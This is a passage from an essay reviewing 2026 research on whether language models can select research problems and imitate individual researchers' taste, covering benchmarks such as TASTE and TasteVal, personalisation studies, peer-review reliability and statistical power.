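They measured the overlap in references, and also had language models summarise each document's problem, motivation, approach, research plan and type of contribution and check which of these matched. Rarer matches counted for more:

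weight = −log₂ p.

Here p is the share of human papers that match another human paper on that part. In machine learning systems, 28% of human papers shared a problem with another and 4% shared an approach. A matching approach therefore counted about two and a half times as much as a matching problem.

The human level is how well the 2026 papers match one another. The proposals reached about 26% of that level on references and 18% on ideas. The human level for ideas is itself only 11% to 14%, so the proposals covered roughly 2% of the human ideas. Telling the models which topics were crowded, or showing them one another's proposals, made little difference. Having them write up to 17 times as many proposals helped only slightly.

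The humans had an advantage because they could build on papers from 2026, while the models could search and cite only older ones. Four of the six models came out in 2026 and may have been trained on some of that year's papers, but they reached about 14% of the human level on ideas, compared with 26% for the two older models. Zhong and colleagues also tested mostly small or inexpensive models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, and none of the flagships from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

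Zhong and colleagues conclude that models struggle mainly with how to pursue a direction and less with what to work on, but their data are less reassuring about problem selection than this suggests. In each area, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals matched the problems of at most 3.5% of human papers, while 19% to 28% of human papers shared a problem with another human paper. When the model chose its own topics in automated research, it covered 36 different tasks, compared with 200 in the same number of human papers. It covered 125 when Zhong and colleagues assigned the topics, which means much of that variety came from the assignment.

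Matching the research community's ideas is also a poor test of elite taste. A model that reproduced only the ten best of the 5,188 human papers on machine learning systems would cover just 0.2% of them. The models that matched more human ideas did not write better proposals. Llama 4 Scout matched the most and received the lowest overall rating from expert reviewers, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash was among the models that matched the fewest and received the highest rating.

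These ratings came from 11 reviewers, who read 96 proposals and 96 human papers without being told which were which. On a scale of 0 to 100, they rated the human papers' chance of success at 71 on average and the proposals' at 50. Proposals that matched no human paper scored lowest, at 47, and human papers that matched no proposal scored 72. Zhong and colleagues infer that the unmatched proposals are weaker ideas rather than overlooked opportunities. That is probably true on average, but the sample included only 48 of them, so it could easily have missed a few excellent ones. The reviewers also guessed that 86% of the proposals were AI-written, which may have lowered the proposals' scores.

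### Attempts at whole projects

Choosing a good research direction helps little if the researcher gives up on it too early. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate budget for computing. Researchers who had written the original papers graded the agents' two papers as conference submissions, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejecting both.

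The agents' first hypotheses closely resembled the ones the human authors had started with, and the agents tried the most ambitious ones first. But they abandoned these hypotheses after tests that were too small to be conclusive. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing direction. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways.

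The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and two papers are a small sample. Humans had chosen the questions, so the failures are mainly in tactical taste. The resemblance between the first hypotheses is encouraging for the proposal because it suggests that models can predict what capable researchers would try first, though not that they can predict when an exceptional researcher would persist.

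Other tests of AI research give similar results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI, answers "No", based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval.

The company Prime Intellect had several models try to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model. The models had no internet access and started from 3,290 steps, while the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 and Opus 5 did much better than the others, partly because they chose better experiments, but no attempt produced a fundamentally new method.

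Agents can also choose the question themselves. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) ran an agent five times, from choosing a question to revising a finished paper, without human input on the research. AI reviewers judged all five papers to be at or near the standard of an academic workshop. While developing the system, Fujimura noticed that changing the one or two sentences that set the research area changed the agent's questions a lot. So in a prompt about a great researcher, a few words about her field could affect the choice of problem more than anything that indicates her taste.

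### Results on newer models

Tactical taste seems to be improving quickly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models fixed research problems and had a separate coding agent run the experiments each model designed. It measures taste by how much computing a model's experiments need to match a human expert's score, so a model that needs half as much has twice the taste. From 2023 to December 2025, the best models' taste on this measure doubled about every 14 months, and since then it has doubled about every three months. At that rate it would grow tenfold in ten months, but doubling times within the estimate's confidence interval would give anything from a fourfold to a nearly sixtyfold increase.

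Models have improved less on tests where they choose between two options. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) describes one that uses decisions from long research and engineering tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, choosing correctly with the options in both orders 59.7% of the time, compared with 59.5% for the older GPT-5.5. On pairs of AI safety proposals, Baig and colleagues report 60% for Claude Fable 5, compared with an estimated 77% agreement among experienced researchers.

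The most recent evidence comes from researchers who use these models daily. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article about the report, adds that staff credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. But one specialist in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, said an agent had suggested important ideas. The staff still considered themselves better than the models at choosing promising directions, although another pretraining specialist was not at all sure this would last.

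## Whether models can reproduce one particular researcher's choices

Fine-tuned models learn what a field tends to value, but the proposal requires predicting what a particular kind of person would choose. This is worth the extra effort only if it improves on predicting what her field would choose. Any improvement has to come from her *individual taste*, meaning how her preferences differ from population taste. Studies from 2026 gave models different amounts of information about researchers, from a bare mention to about 1,600 ratings by one person, and tested how well the models predicted those researchers' choices.

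### Asking what the authors would choose

The easiest method is to ask the model what the researchers would do. Trehan and Chopra tried this with 80 pairs of possible next steps for 19 recent machine-learning papers. Each prompt summarised a project's goal, hypotheses and results, then offered two directions, one recommended by the paper's authors and one taken from a similar paper. Trehan and Chopra first asked eight models which direction the project should pursue, showing each pair in both orders. Depending on the model, the authors' direction was chosen both times for 45% to 68% of the pairs, and the alternative both times for 15% to 36%. For the remaining pairs, the answer depended on the order.

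Trehan and Chopra then went back to the pairs where a model had consistently preferred the alternative, and this time asked which direction the researchers behind the work would be more likely to choose. Seven of the models had 157 such cases between them. The model kept its answer in 114 cases (73%), became inconsistent in 32 (20%) and switched to the researchers' direction in 11 (7%).

Even that 7% may have little to do with the authors, because models also switched in 7% of cases when the research goal was deleted from the original prompt, and in 5% when the words giving the model the role of a research assistant were deleted. However, two models switched more often in response to the question about the authors than to any other change. GPT-5.2 Pro switched in five of 24 cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in three of 21.

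One of Claude Opus 4.5's switches concerned a team of AI agents for scientific work. For the original question, the model chose better control of long tasks, because 90% accuracy at each step leaves only a 35% chance of getting through ten steps. For the question about the authors, it focused on the weakest agent's 75% accuracy and chose the authors' plan to improve the software that coordinates the agents. It found both reasons in the same summary, and predicting another person's choice should involve roughly this kind of change in reasoning.

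The test can't show whether the new question helps overall. Trehan and Chopra repeated only the cases where the model had disagreed with the authors, so they couldn't see whether the question would also turn some matching answers into mismatches. The prompt didn't name the authors or describe their earlier work, so a model could learn about them only from the project.

In 64 of the 80 pairs, however, the authors' direction was closer in meaning to the project summary than the alternative was. A program that always picked the option closer to the summary would have scored 80%, better than any of the models. Authors tend to recommend steps close to what they have just done, and the models apparently made too little use of this.

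### Learning from fifteen choices

A model can learn more about a researcher from choices she has already made. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, studied seven researchers who work on quantum algorithms. They turned published papers into proposals by rewriting the results as aims or hypotheses. Each researcher chose one proposal from each of 25 pairs and rated their confidence in each choice. Fifteen of each researcher's choices were for learning and ten for testing.

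A method gets credit for a test pair only if it picks the researcher's choice in both orders of presentation. Pairs on which the researcher was more confident also count for more:

score = Σ dᵢ × correctᵢ / Σ dᵢ, where dᵢ = 2 × |pᵢ − 0.5|.

Here correctᵢ is 1 if both answers for pair i are right and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is the researcher's probability that the first proposal is better. A choice made with 90% confidence has a weight of 0.8, one made with 60% confidence has a weight of 0.2, and one made with 50% confidence has a weight of 0.

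Fan and colleagues had a language model score every proposal from 0 to 3 on generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity. A formula then compares two proposals:

preference for A over B = Σₖ wₖ × (A's score on criterion k − B's score on criterion k) + rule adjustments.

The weights wₖ set how much each criterion matters. The rules cover preferences that depend on circumstances, such as liking novelty only in proposals that also have some other feature. In the population version, which uses no data about the individual, the weights and rules come from the judgments of three language models that had access to how the field later received each paper. The personal version adjusts the weights to fit a researcher's 15 choices. It then adds rules for recurring errors, but only if a rule increases the number of the 15 choices predicted correctly and makes no correct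 prediction wrong.

| Method | Score on the seven researchers' choices |
|---|---|
| Prompt containing the researcher's 15 choices | 0.479 |
| Prompt containing a profile based on the 15 choices | 0.481 |
| Population formula, no personal data | 0.680 |
| Formula with personal weights | 0.679 |
| Formula with personal weights and rules | 0.693 |

Personal data therefore raised the formula's score by only 0.013. The test had 70 comparisons, so if they had equal weight, the gain would be less than one comparison. The quality of the population version mattered much more. When Fan and colleagues replaced it with other automatic judges of research and kept the same 15 choices, the final score ranged from 0.583 to 0.667. It was 0.644 with the citation-trained model by Tong and colleagues.

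The poor results for prompting seem to count against this approach, but the scoring method may explain part of them. A prompted model can lose credit for changing its choice when the two proposals are swapped, whereas the formula always picks the same one because the swap only reverses the sign of its result. As in Wen and colleagues' test, a score near 0.5 could therefore come from a model with useful knowledge whose choices are easily changed by the order.

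Prompting also worked much better with Claude Opus 5 than with GPT-5.5. With Claude Opus 5, the prompt with a profile scored 0.634, close to the full personal formula's 0.664. Fan and colleagues do not report the model's score without a profile, so some of the 0.634 may reflect its general judgment of quantum research.

Personal data helped more when the model scored lower without it. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.538 with no personal choices, 0.648 with 13, and 0.613 with all 15. The overall gain of 0.075 amounts to about five of the 70 comparisons, which is still too few to measure it precisely.

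The researchers did differ from one another, sometimes sharply. Two of them compared the same ten pairs and disagreed on five. A population model has to give the same answer for both people, so it must be wrong about one of them whenever they disagree. If two people disagree on a fraction d of the pairs, its average accuracy can't exceed

1 − d/2,

which is 75% in this case. The population formula got 11 of the 20 choices right and the personal version 14. The improvement was uneven, with one researcher's score rising from four to eight out of ten and the other's falling from seven to six. Fifteen choices can evidently teach a model something true about one person and something misleading about another.

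### Simulated versions of prominent researchers

The seven researchers were not selected for exceptional records. Fan and colleagues came closer to testing the proposal with 50 simulated researchers, whose profiles they built from the publication histories of prominent quantum researchers. Like the real researchers, each simulated researcher made 15 choices for learning and ten for testing. The population formula scored 0.537 on the simulated researchers' choices, and the full personal version scored 0.588.

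That gain is larger than the one for real researchers and comes from 500 test comparisons instead of 70. However, simulations of the prominent researchers made these choices, so the result shows that a model can learn preferences that a simulation derived from someone's papers. If the papers leave out what made the researcher exceptional, the simulation probably leaves it out too, and a model could predict the simulation perfectly without getting any better at predicting the researcher. Fan and colleagues report the simulated results separately and do not count them as human evidence.

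Twenty real researchers from several disciplines also used the system to explore proposals. When the personal formula and a prompt containing the user's history recommended different proposals, and the user engaged more with one by opening, editing or adopting it, that proposal came from the formula 68% of the time. The formula also included the population version, which may account for much of its advantage.

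### Learning from 2,000 ratings

Fifteen choices may be too few. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected far more data from each person. Two PhD researchers separately rated the same 2,000 research ideas, five for each of 400 requests, on a scale from −2 to 2. Three language models also rated all the ideas.

For each of the five raters, Gu and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the same 27-billion-parameter model to predict that rater's scores. They used 320 of the requests for training and the other 80 for testing. The test was to put two ideas for the same request in the order the rater preferred, leaving out ties, so guessing would score 50%. They tested every copy on every rater, which shows how well one person's ratings predict another's:

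| Whose ratings the model learned from | Accuracy for the first PhD researcher | Accuracy for the second PhD researcher |
|---|---|---|
| The same researcher | 76.56% | 79.96% |
| The other PhD researcher | 74.67% | 74.64% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.11% | 61.96% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.49% | 52.97% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.44% | 45.81% |

A colleague's ratings were nearly as useful as the researcher's own. For the first researcher, the model scored 26.6 percentage points above guessing with her own ratings and 24.7 points above with her colleague's, which is 93% of the gain from her own. For the second, a colleague's ratings gave 82% of the gain. Using about 1,600 of the researcher's own ratings instead of a colleague's added two to five percentage points.

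Even this may overstate the role of individual taste. Gu and colleagues decided when to stop training each model by testing it on the 80 test requests against the ratings of the researcher it was learning from, which gives a researcher's own model a slight advantage. But the two researchers seem to belong to the same laboratory, so some of the taste they share may be the laboratory's rather than that of researchers in general. Two people from different fields might have much less in common.

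The language models' ratings were much less useful for predicting the humans' preferences. For the second researcher, the model that learned from Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than guessing. The comparison is not entirely fair, because only the models that learned from language models' ratings also received a literature review. But the language models clearly had tastes in common. When predicting Gemini 3.7 Flash's preferences, the model that learned from Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 91.3%, compared with 91.9% for the model that learned from Gemini.

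When a post-trained model has little information about a researcher, it may fall back on the preferences that language models share. An ordinary colleague's preferences would then predict an exceptional researcher's choices better than the model would. The three models that supplied the population judgments for Fan and colleagues were more useful, but they had evidence of how the field later received the work, such as citations and follow-up research. The models in *TIGER* had no such evidence because they were rating ideas that nobody had yet carried out.

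### From predicting ratings to writing ideas

Gu and colleagues next used each rater's model to train a small language model, with 8 billion parameters, to write ideas that the rater would like. Training rewarded a high predicted rating and subtracted penalties for faults such as misrepresenting earlier work or proposing an infeasible study. Each rater then compared the resulting ideas with ideas by GPT-4.1, without knowing which was which:

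| Rater | Times the rater preferred the personalised model |
|---|---|
| First PhD researcher | 19 of 30 (63%) |
| Second PhD researcher | 17 of 30 (57%) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 46 of 76 (61%) |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 52 of 76 (68%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43 of 76 (57%) |

The two PhD researchers together preferred the personalised ideas in 36 of 60 comparisons. If they had no real preference, a result at least that high would occur about 8% of the time. Even if the preference is real, it may not come from individual taste, because training could have produced ideas that both of them liked.

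To separate these explanations, each researcher would have to compare ideas from their own model with ideas from the other researcher's model. Gu and colleagues did this only with the language models as judges. A judge preferred ideas written for another judge between 3% and 37% of the time, so the training captured differences between the judges. Nobody knows whether it would also capture differences between two human colleagues, whose ratings predict each other well.

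General quality had a larger effect than personal taste in a further test, where GPT-5.6 Terra was the only judge. It preferred the full system to a version without predicted ratings in 51 of 76 comparisons, and to a version without penalties for poor quality in 69 of 76. A model trained only to match a particular researcher's taste may therefore write ideas that she would reject.

### What a publication record reveals

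Few exceptional researchers will rate 2,000 ideas, and some are no longer alive, but a model can learn a lot about them from their published papers. *MUSES* (Pandey, Kwon and Yu, 2026) tested whether a researcher's past papers predict the literature that the next paper she leads will draw on. Programs ranked 2.33 million earlier papers without seeing anything about the new project, and the main test counted only works she had never cited before.

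Suggestions based on a researcher's own history scored 6.3 to 6.9 times as high on a standard measure of ranking quality as suggestions based on the histories of other researchers with similar topics. In 30% to 37% of cases, depending on the method, the top 100 suggestions included at least one work that the researcher later cited, compared with 5% for a list of the most-cited papers.

This result may not conflict with the small gains from personal history in the other studies, because the task is different. A researcher's papers reveal her subject in detail, including the methods, materials and neighbouring topics she is likely to use. That knowledge may do little to help predict which of two proposals in the subject she would choose. The new paper's title alone raised one program's success rate by about 7 to 21 percentage points, so her history had left much about the project open.

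Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *PreScience*, came closer to testing what researchers do with the literature they use. They gave GPT-5 the most influential references of a future AI paper and asked it to write the paper's title and abstract. Another language model scored how similar they were to the real ones from 1 to 10. The average was 5.64 with the references alone and 5.72 when GPT-5 also received earlier papers by the future paper's authors. Presenting one of the references as the prediction scored 4.31.

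The gain of 0.08 is reliable but tiny. It would probably be larger if GPT-5 had not already had the references, because the authors' choice of references reflects their taste. Together with Pandey and colleagues' results, the gain suggests that a prompt with a great researcher's name and papers would lead a model to the right part of her field, but that her papers would help much less with predicting what she would do there.

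### Why a small personal gain might still matter

The studies that used real researchers' judgments all found that people who do similar research share much of their taste, at least the part that a model can learn from their choices. Their judgments overlapped partly because many of the comparisons were easy. The 2,000 ideas came from models ranging from one with 8 billion parameters to GPT-5.6 Sol, and two competent researchers will usually agree that a confused idea is worse than a clear one.

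Suppose that everyone agrees on 80% of the pairs in a test and that the other 20% depend on individual taste. A perfect population model would score 90%, because it would get all of the agreed pairs and half of the others right. A perfect model of the individual would score 100%. The gap could be much larger for a user who has already discarded the weak ideas, because every remaining choice may depend on taste, in which case the population model would score 50%.

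An exceptional researcher makes her most valuable choices when she picks among ideas that all look good, or picks one that her colleagues would discard. Easy comparisons are therefore a poor way to measure how much her individual taste matters. A better test would use only proposals that most experts in the field rate about equally, or on which she is known to disagree with them.

Such a test would need many comparisons to detect a small gain. If a personal model and a population model disagree on 10% of the pairs, and the personal model is right on 60% of those, its overall accuracy is two percentage points higher. A study would need roughly 1,900 comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Restricting the test to pairs on which the models disagree would reduce the number to about 190, but a very good researcher would still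 have to agree to judge them.

None of these studies involved researchers whose taste anyone had verified as exceptional. Fan and colleagues recruited working quantum researchers, Gu and colleagues used two PhD researchers, and Trehan and Chopra chose papers mainly from established groups. The studies also didn't check which of the preferred directions succeeded. A model that predicted these people's choices more accurately would therefore not necessarily give better advice.

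### Tacit knowledge

Individual taste may also be hard to learn from text because researchers can't fully put it into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in 1966 that people know more than they can tell. A cyclist can balance without being able to explain how, and an experienced researcher may be sure that a project will fail before she can say why. If the best part of her judgment is *tacit* in this sense, she never wrote it down for a model to read.

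Whether this is a serious obstacle depends on why people can't put the knowledge into words. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) contrasts two explanations. The first is that the knowledge could be explained in principle but involves too many conditions to write out or to apply in time. The sociologist Harry Collins takes this view of riding a bicycle. The paper argues for the second, that no number of separate "if this, then that" rules can express knowledge in which many quantities vary together continuously.

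Both explanations are about stating knowledge as rules, and a language model doesn't need rules. Strong chess players can't fully explain their judgment either, but chess models learn to predict their moves well because game records contain every position and move. A model needs enough examples of a person's judgments, along with the situation in which the person made each one.

Research leaves far fewer such examples. Papers rarely mention the rejected options, and they omit some of what led to the choice. Pandey and colleagues asked authors which earlier works had shaped or inspired their papers. For 313 papers with complete reference lists, the authors named 839 works, and 89 of these (about 11%) were missing from the references. The true share of missing influences is probably higher, because the survey gave authors a shortlist from their own references and covered published works, not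 conversations or failed experiments.

Much of what looks like tacit knowledge may therefore be ordinary information that nobody recorded. When Mitchison gave up on the components of centrosomes and turned to single microtubules, he knew how his assay behaved and how badly the first project was going. A model with his judgment but without that information would have had no particular reason to make the same choice.

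Laboratory notebooks, recorded talks, comments on students' plans and lists of rejected ideas could supply some of what is missing, because they show a researcher's judgment in particular situations. Trehan and Chopra recommend collecting records of how experts steer a project from one direction to the next, instead of relying on the future work that papers mention. Rejected ideas are especially useful because the model can compare each one with what the researcher did instead.

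Collecting 2,000 ratings like those in *TIGER* would take a researcher 100 hours at three minutes per idea. If she instead noted her verdict on ten ideas a week as they came up in her normal work, she would need nearly four years. But these notes would cover real decisions, with her reasons and the state of the project at the time. She could also add later how her choices turned out, which none of the existing sets of ratings can show.

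Such a record would still miss some of her taste. A list of verdicts covers only the ideas that reached her, and she may be exceptional partly because she has better ideas to begin with. She may also dismiss most bad directions so quickly that she never notices having considered them. For researchers who have died, the record is limited to their surviving papers, letters and notebooks, so a model can often learn least about the researchers whose taste is easiest to judge in hindsight.

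## Telling elite taste from a good imitation of it

Suppose a model has learned all it can from a great researcher's papers and notes, and it proposes a research direction in her style. It starts from an odd result that would have bothered her, dismisses the fashionable approach in one sentence and ends with a small, clever experiment. A user who admires the proposal still doesn't know whether the direction is a good one, because the outcome may take years and most people who could judge the proposal today have worse taste than she does.

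A proposal that sounds like an exceptional researcher's is good evidence that a model has her judgment only if models without it rarely write such proposals. Suppose one model in ten has her judgment and the rest have only her style. If models with her judgment write a convincing proposal 90% of the time, and the others do so 80% of the time, a convincing proposal raises the probability that a model has her judgment from 10% to only 11%.

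### Passing for a particular writer

Language models could copy a thinker's manner long before they could do research. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on Daniel Dennett's works. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions, and took four answers to each from the model without picking the best ones. Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work then tried to identify his answer among the five. They succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing and the 80% that the researchers had expected. On two of the questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's.

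If the experts either recognised Dennett's answer or guessed at random, their score of 51% means they recognised it only about 39% of the time. GPT-3 reasoned poorly by 2026 standards, so a model can evidently sound like Dennett without much of his ability to think. The experts also had an advantage over a judge of research proposals, because one of the options was always the real answer.

Later models can imitate style better than skilled people can. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compares AI and human imitations of 30 authors. Readers preferred the AI's version on style for 29 of the authors and on quality for 28. The exception on style was Tony Tulathimutte. Readers preferred the AI's imitation of him only 18% of the time on style but 55% of the time on quality, so preferring an imitation's quality doesn't imply preferring its style. General readers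 made 63 of the 72 judgments for each author, and experts, meaning readers with training in creative writing, made only nine.

### How TASTE collected its judgments

Research proposals are harder to judge than prose, and TASTE shows how much work it takes to get even moderately reliable opinions about them. Baig and colleagues started from 93 proposals that professional researchers had written for the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month fellowship in AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6 read the proposals and wrote questions that might have motivated them. Baig and colleagues added some questions of their own and kept 45.

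For each question, the model wrote 80 proposals in groups of four. A language model picked the best of each group, then scored how closely each of the remaining 20 resembled any of the human proposals. An AI agent used those scores to choose three good and varied proposals per question, with feedback from people on the variety. Finally, the model expanded each of the 135 proposals and then compressed it to 200 to 250 words. Baig and colleagues believe that selecting for resemblance to human work made the proposals better but less novel, so the set probably contains few strange and brilliant ideas.

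The judges were ten AI safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience. Four of them scored the proposals for each question from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements for about an hour per five questions, and revised their scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, who had not heard the discussion:

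| Judgments | Agreement with the other pair |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion, averaged with the partner's scores | 57% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |

At first the researchers agreed barely more often than chance. Discussion did not improve their judgments overall, but the ones they felt sure of afterwards were more reliable. Perhaps they learned from talking to a colleague which opinions deserved confidence. But the 68% comes from only about 60 comparisons, so the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower.

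Baig and colleagues also had a language model classify 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions. In 17% of them, one researcher had misread the proposal. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. In another 21%, they gave different weights to importance, feasibility and novelty. Discussion can quickly correct a misreading, but it may not resolve a disagreement between people who want different things from research.

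The final benchmark includes only pairs of proposals that one researcher, with strong confidence after discussion, had scored at least two points apart. No proposal appears in more than ten of the 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with the preferred answer 77% of the time. For many pairs, no one outside the discussion had scored both proposals, so they drew a score for each proposal from someone outside the discussion who had rated it, and compared the two scores. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

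A few proposals have a large effect on the estimate. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each, and without those pairs the agreement falls to about 70%. One researcher also supplied the preferred answer for 38 of the 92 pairs, so TASTE partly measures how well a model can predict that person.

### How the models went wrong

Nineteen models tried to predict the preferred answers and scored between 41% and 60%, while guessing would score 50%. The best, Fable 5, rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points. On the 52 pairs without the four most common proposals, Fable 5 scored 62% and trailed the researchers by eight points rather than 17.

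Some errors had nothing to do with research. In the worst case, swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by 25 percentage points on average. Asking the same model again without swapping changed them by 16 points, so much of the change was random. Swapping changed Fable 5's probabilities by only four points. Models that were more sensitive to the order tended to score worse, even though Baig and colleagues averaged the answers for both orders.

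The models also favored proposals that answered the question well, despite instructions not to. When both proposals addressed the same question, 42% of the models' written justifications were based on how well the proposals answered it, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models by an average of 17 points on same-question pairs, though there were only 18 such pairs. This habit could seriously harm problem selection, because a user who asks for the best way to improve a method will tend to get a way to improve it, whereas a great researcher might say that the method isn't worth improving.

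Adding examples of the researchers' past judgments to the scoring instructions helped some models and hurt others. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 48% to 54%, while Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%. The justifications offer a possible explanation. One model wrote that a certain researcher usually gave a 3, marked down projects that relied on synthetic data and liked security measurements on real software, and it used those habits to predict her scores. Rules like these can predict a person's scores even if the model can't tell which projects would matter. A model that imitates a great researcher might likewise learn that she likes small experiments and distrusts large datasets, and then propose small experiments that produce nothing useful.

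In a separate test, Baig and colleagues asked models which proposal in each pair was more important, more feasible or more novel. For five leading models, the importance ratings correlated at 0.56 to 0.83 with the models' own preferences, but at only 0.07 to 0.23 with the researchers'. The novelty ratings correlated at 0.36 to 0.51 with the researchers' preferences, but little or not at all with the models' own. The models could apparently recognise something that the researchers valued, but they gave it little weight. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites a similar finding that language models reviewing papers concentrate on technical validity and pay less attention to novelty than experts do.

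### Experienced judges and the best work

TASTE's judges were experienced, but nobody had shown that any of them had elite taste. On their scale, a 1 meant typical output from a language model and a 5 meant a proposal at the level of a full-time researcher. They gave a 5 in 20 of 1,071 ratings. Of the 50 proposals in the final benchmark, 42 had a score of 3 or lower from the researcher who set the answer. A model could therefore match the researchers' 77% by learning to tell passable proposals from weak ones, without being able to tell an excellent proposal from a good one.

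In December 2025, Baig and colleagues also entered two AI-written proposals in the first round of selection for the fellowship, without telling the selectors. They had picked the two from 40 and lightly edited the style. Nobody noticed that a language model had written them, though one ranked last out of 74. The other ranked 37th.

Judges seem to agree least about the very best work. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent 10% of its 2021 submissions to two independent committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have differed on 35%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

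The committees also selected papers for special presentation. One chose 29 and the other 25, but only three papers were on both lists, compared with about one expected by chance. Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that this choice depends partly on what would interest a wide audience, so it isn't purely a judgment of quality. When co-authors ranked the papers they had written together, they also disagreed about the relative merits roughly a third of the time.

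*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisits an earlier experiment at the same conference, comparing reviewers' scores for papers submitted in 2014 with the papers' citations seven years later. Among accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence could trace, it was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Accepted papers all had fairly high scores, and a narrow range tends to weaken any correlation, but the result fits Cortes and Lawrence's conclusion that reviewers are better at spotting weak papers than strong ones.

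Agreement does not guarantee that judges are right, either. Cortes and Lawrence note that two committees would agree perfectly if both accepted the papers with the longest reference lists. The higher agreement in TASTE shows that researchers shared an opinion about the remaining pairs, but that opinion could be wrong.

### How many comparisons a test would need

Unreliable judges make a real difference in taste very hard to detect. Suppose a test pairs an elite researcher's choice with an imitator's, and the elite choice is truly better in 70% of pairs. Judges who are right 60% of the time will prefer the elite choice when it is better and they are right, or when it is worse and they are wrong:

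0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54.

A large advantage in taste has become a preference of 54% to 46%. More generally, if the elite choice is better in a fraction q of pairs and the judges are right a fraction a of the time, then

preference for the elite choice = 0.5 + 2 × (q − 0.5) × (a − 0.5).

A study needs about 1,200 comparisons to have an 80% chance of telling 54% from 50%, assuming a two-sided test at the 5% level and independent pairs. Judges who are right 77% of the time would prefer the elite choice in 61% of pairs, and the study would then need only about 170 comparisons. The required number is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the distance from 50%.

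These two levels of accuracy are realistic. If two judges are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree 52% of the time, about as often as TASTE's researchers did at first. At 77% accuracy they agree 65% of the time, close to the 68% for strong-confidence judgments after discussion. But those judgments made up less than a fifth of the comparisons after discussion. To collect 170 of them, a study might have to show its judges about 900 pairs, which could cancel most of the reduction in comparisons.

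An elite researcher may also not have hundreds of choices to offer, so several judges could look at each pair. If five independent judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right 68% of the time, which reduces the number of pairs needed from 1,200 to about 370. But the total number of judgments rises to more than 1,800, and the vote helps less if the judges share the misconceptions of their field.

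### Ideas that lost their advantage

If judges cannot tell from a proposal, someone can carry out the research and see. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, did this on an unusual scale. They had ideas for research on language models from an earlier study, in which experts had rated ideas by an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet above ideas by human researchers. They assigned 43 of these ideas at random to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours on each one and wrote a short paper. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the central method. Reviewers then scored the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from:

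| Average score out of ten | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. Afterwards the human ideas led on all four, but with only 43 projects that lead could be due to chance. The most important result here is that the AI ideas no longer had the large advantage they had on paper.

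Reviewers who see only an idea often assume that the method will work. Once they had results, they noticed weak performance, missing comparisons with earlier methods and high computing costs. One AI idea had impressed reviewers with a plan to recruit native speakers and cultural experts as evaluators. This was too expensive, so the researcher used a language model instead. A reviewer of the finished paper then complained that nobody had checked the outputs by hand. Researchers also dropped human evaluation from five other AI ideas, though excluding all six didn't change the conclusions. An imitator can easily add an ambitious plan to make a proposal more exciting to people who don't have to carry it out.

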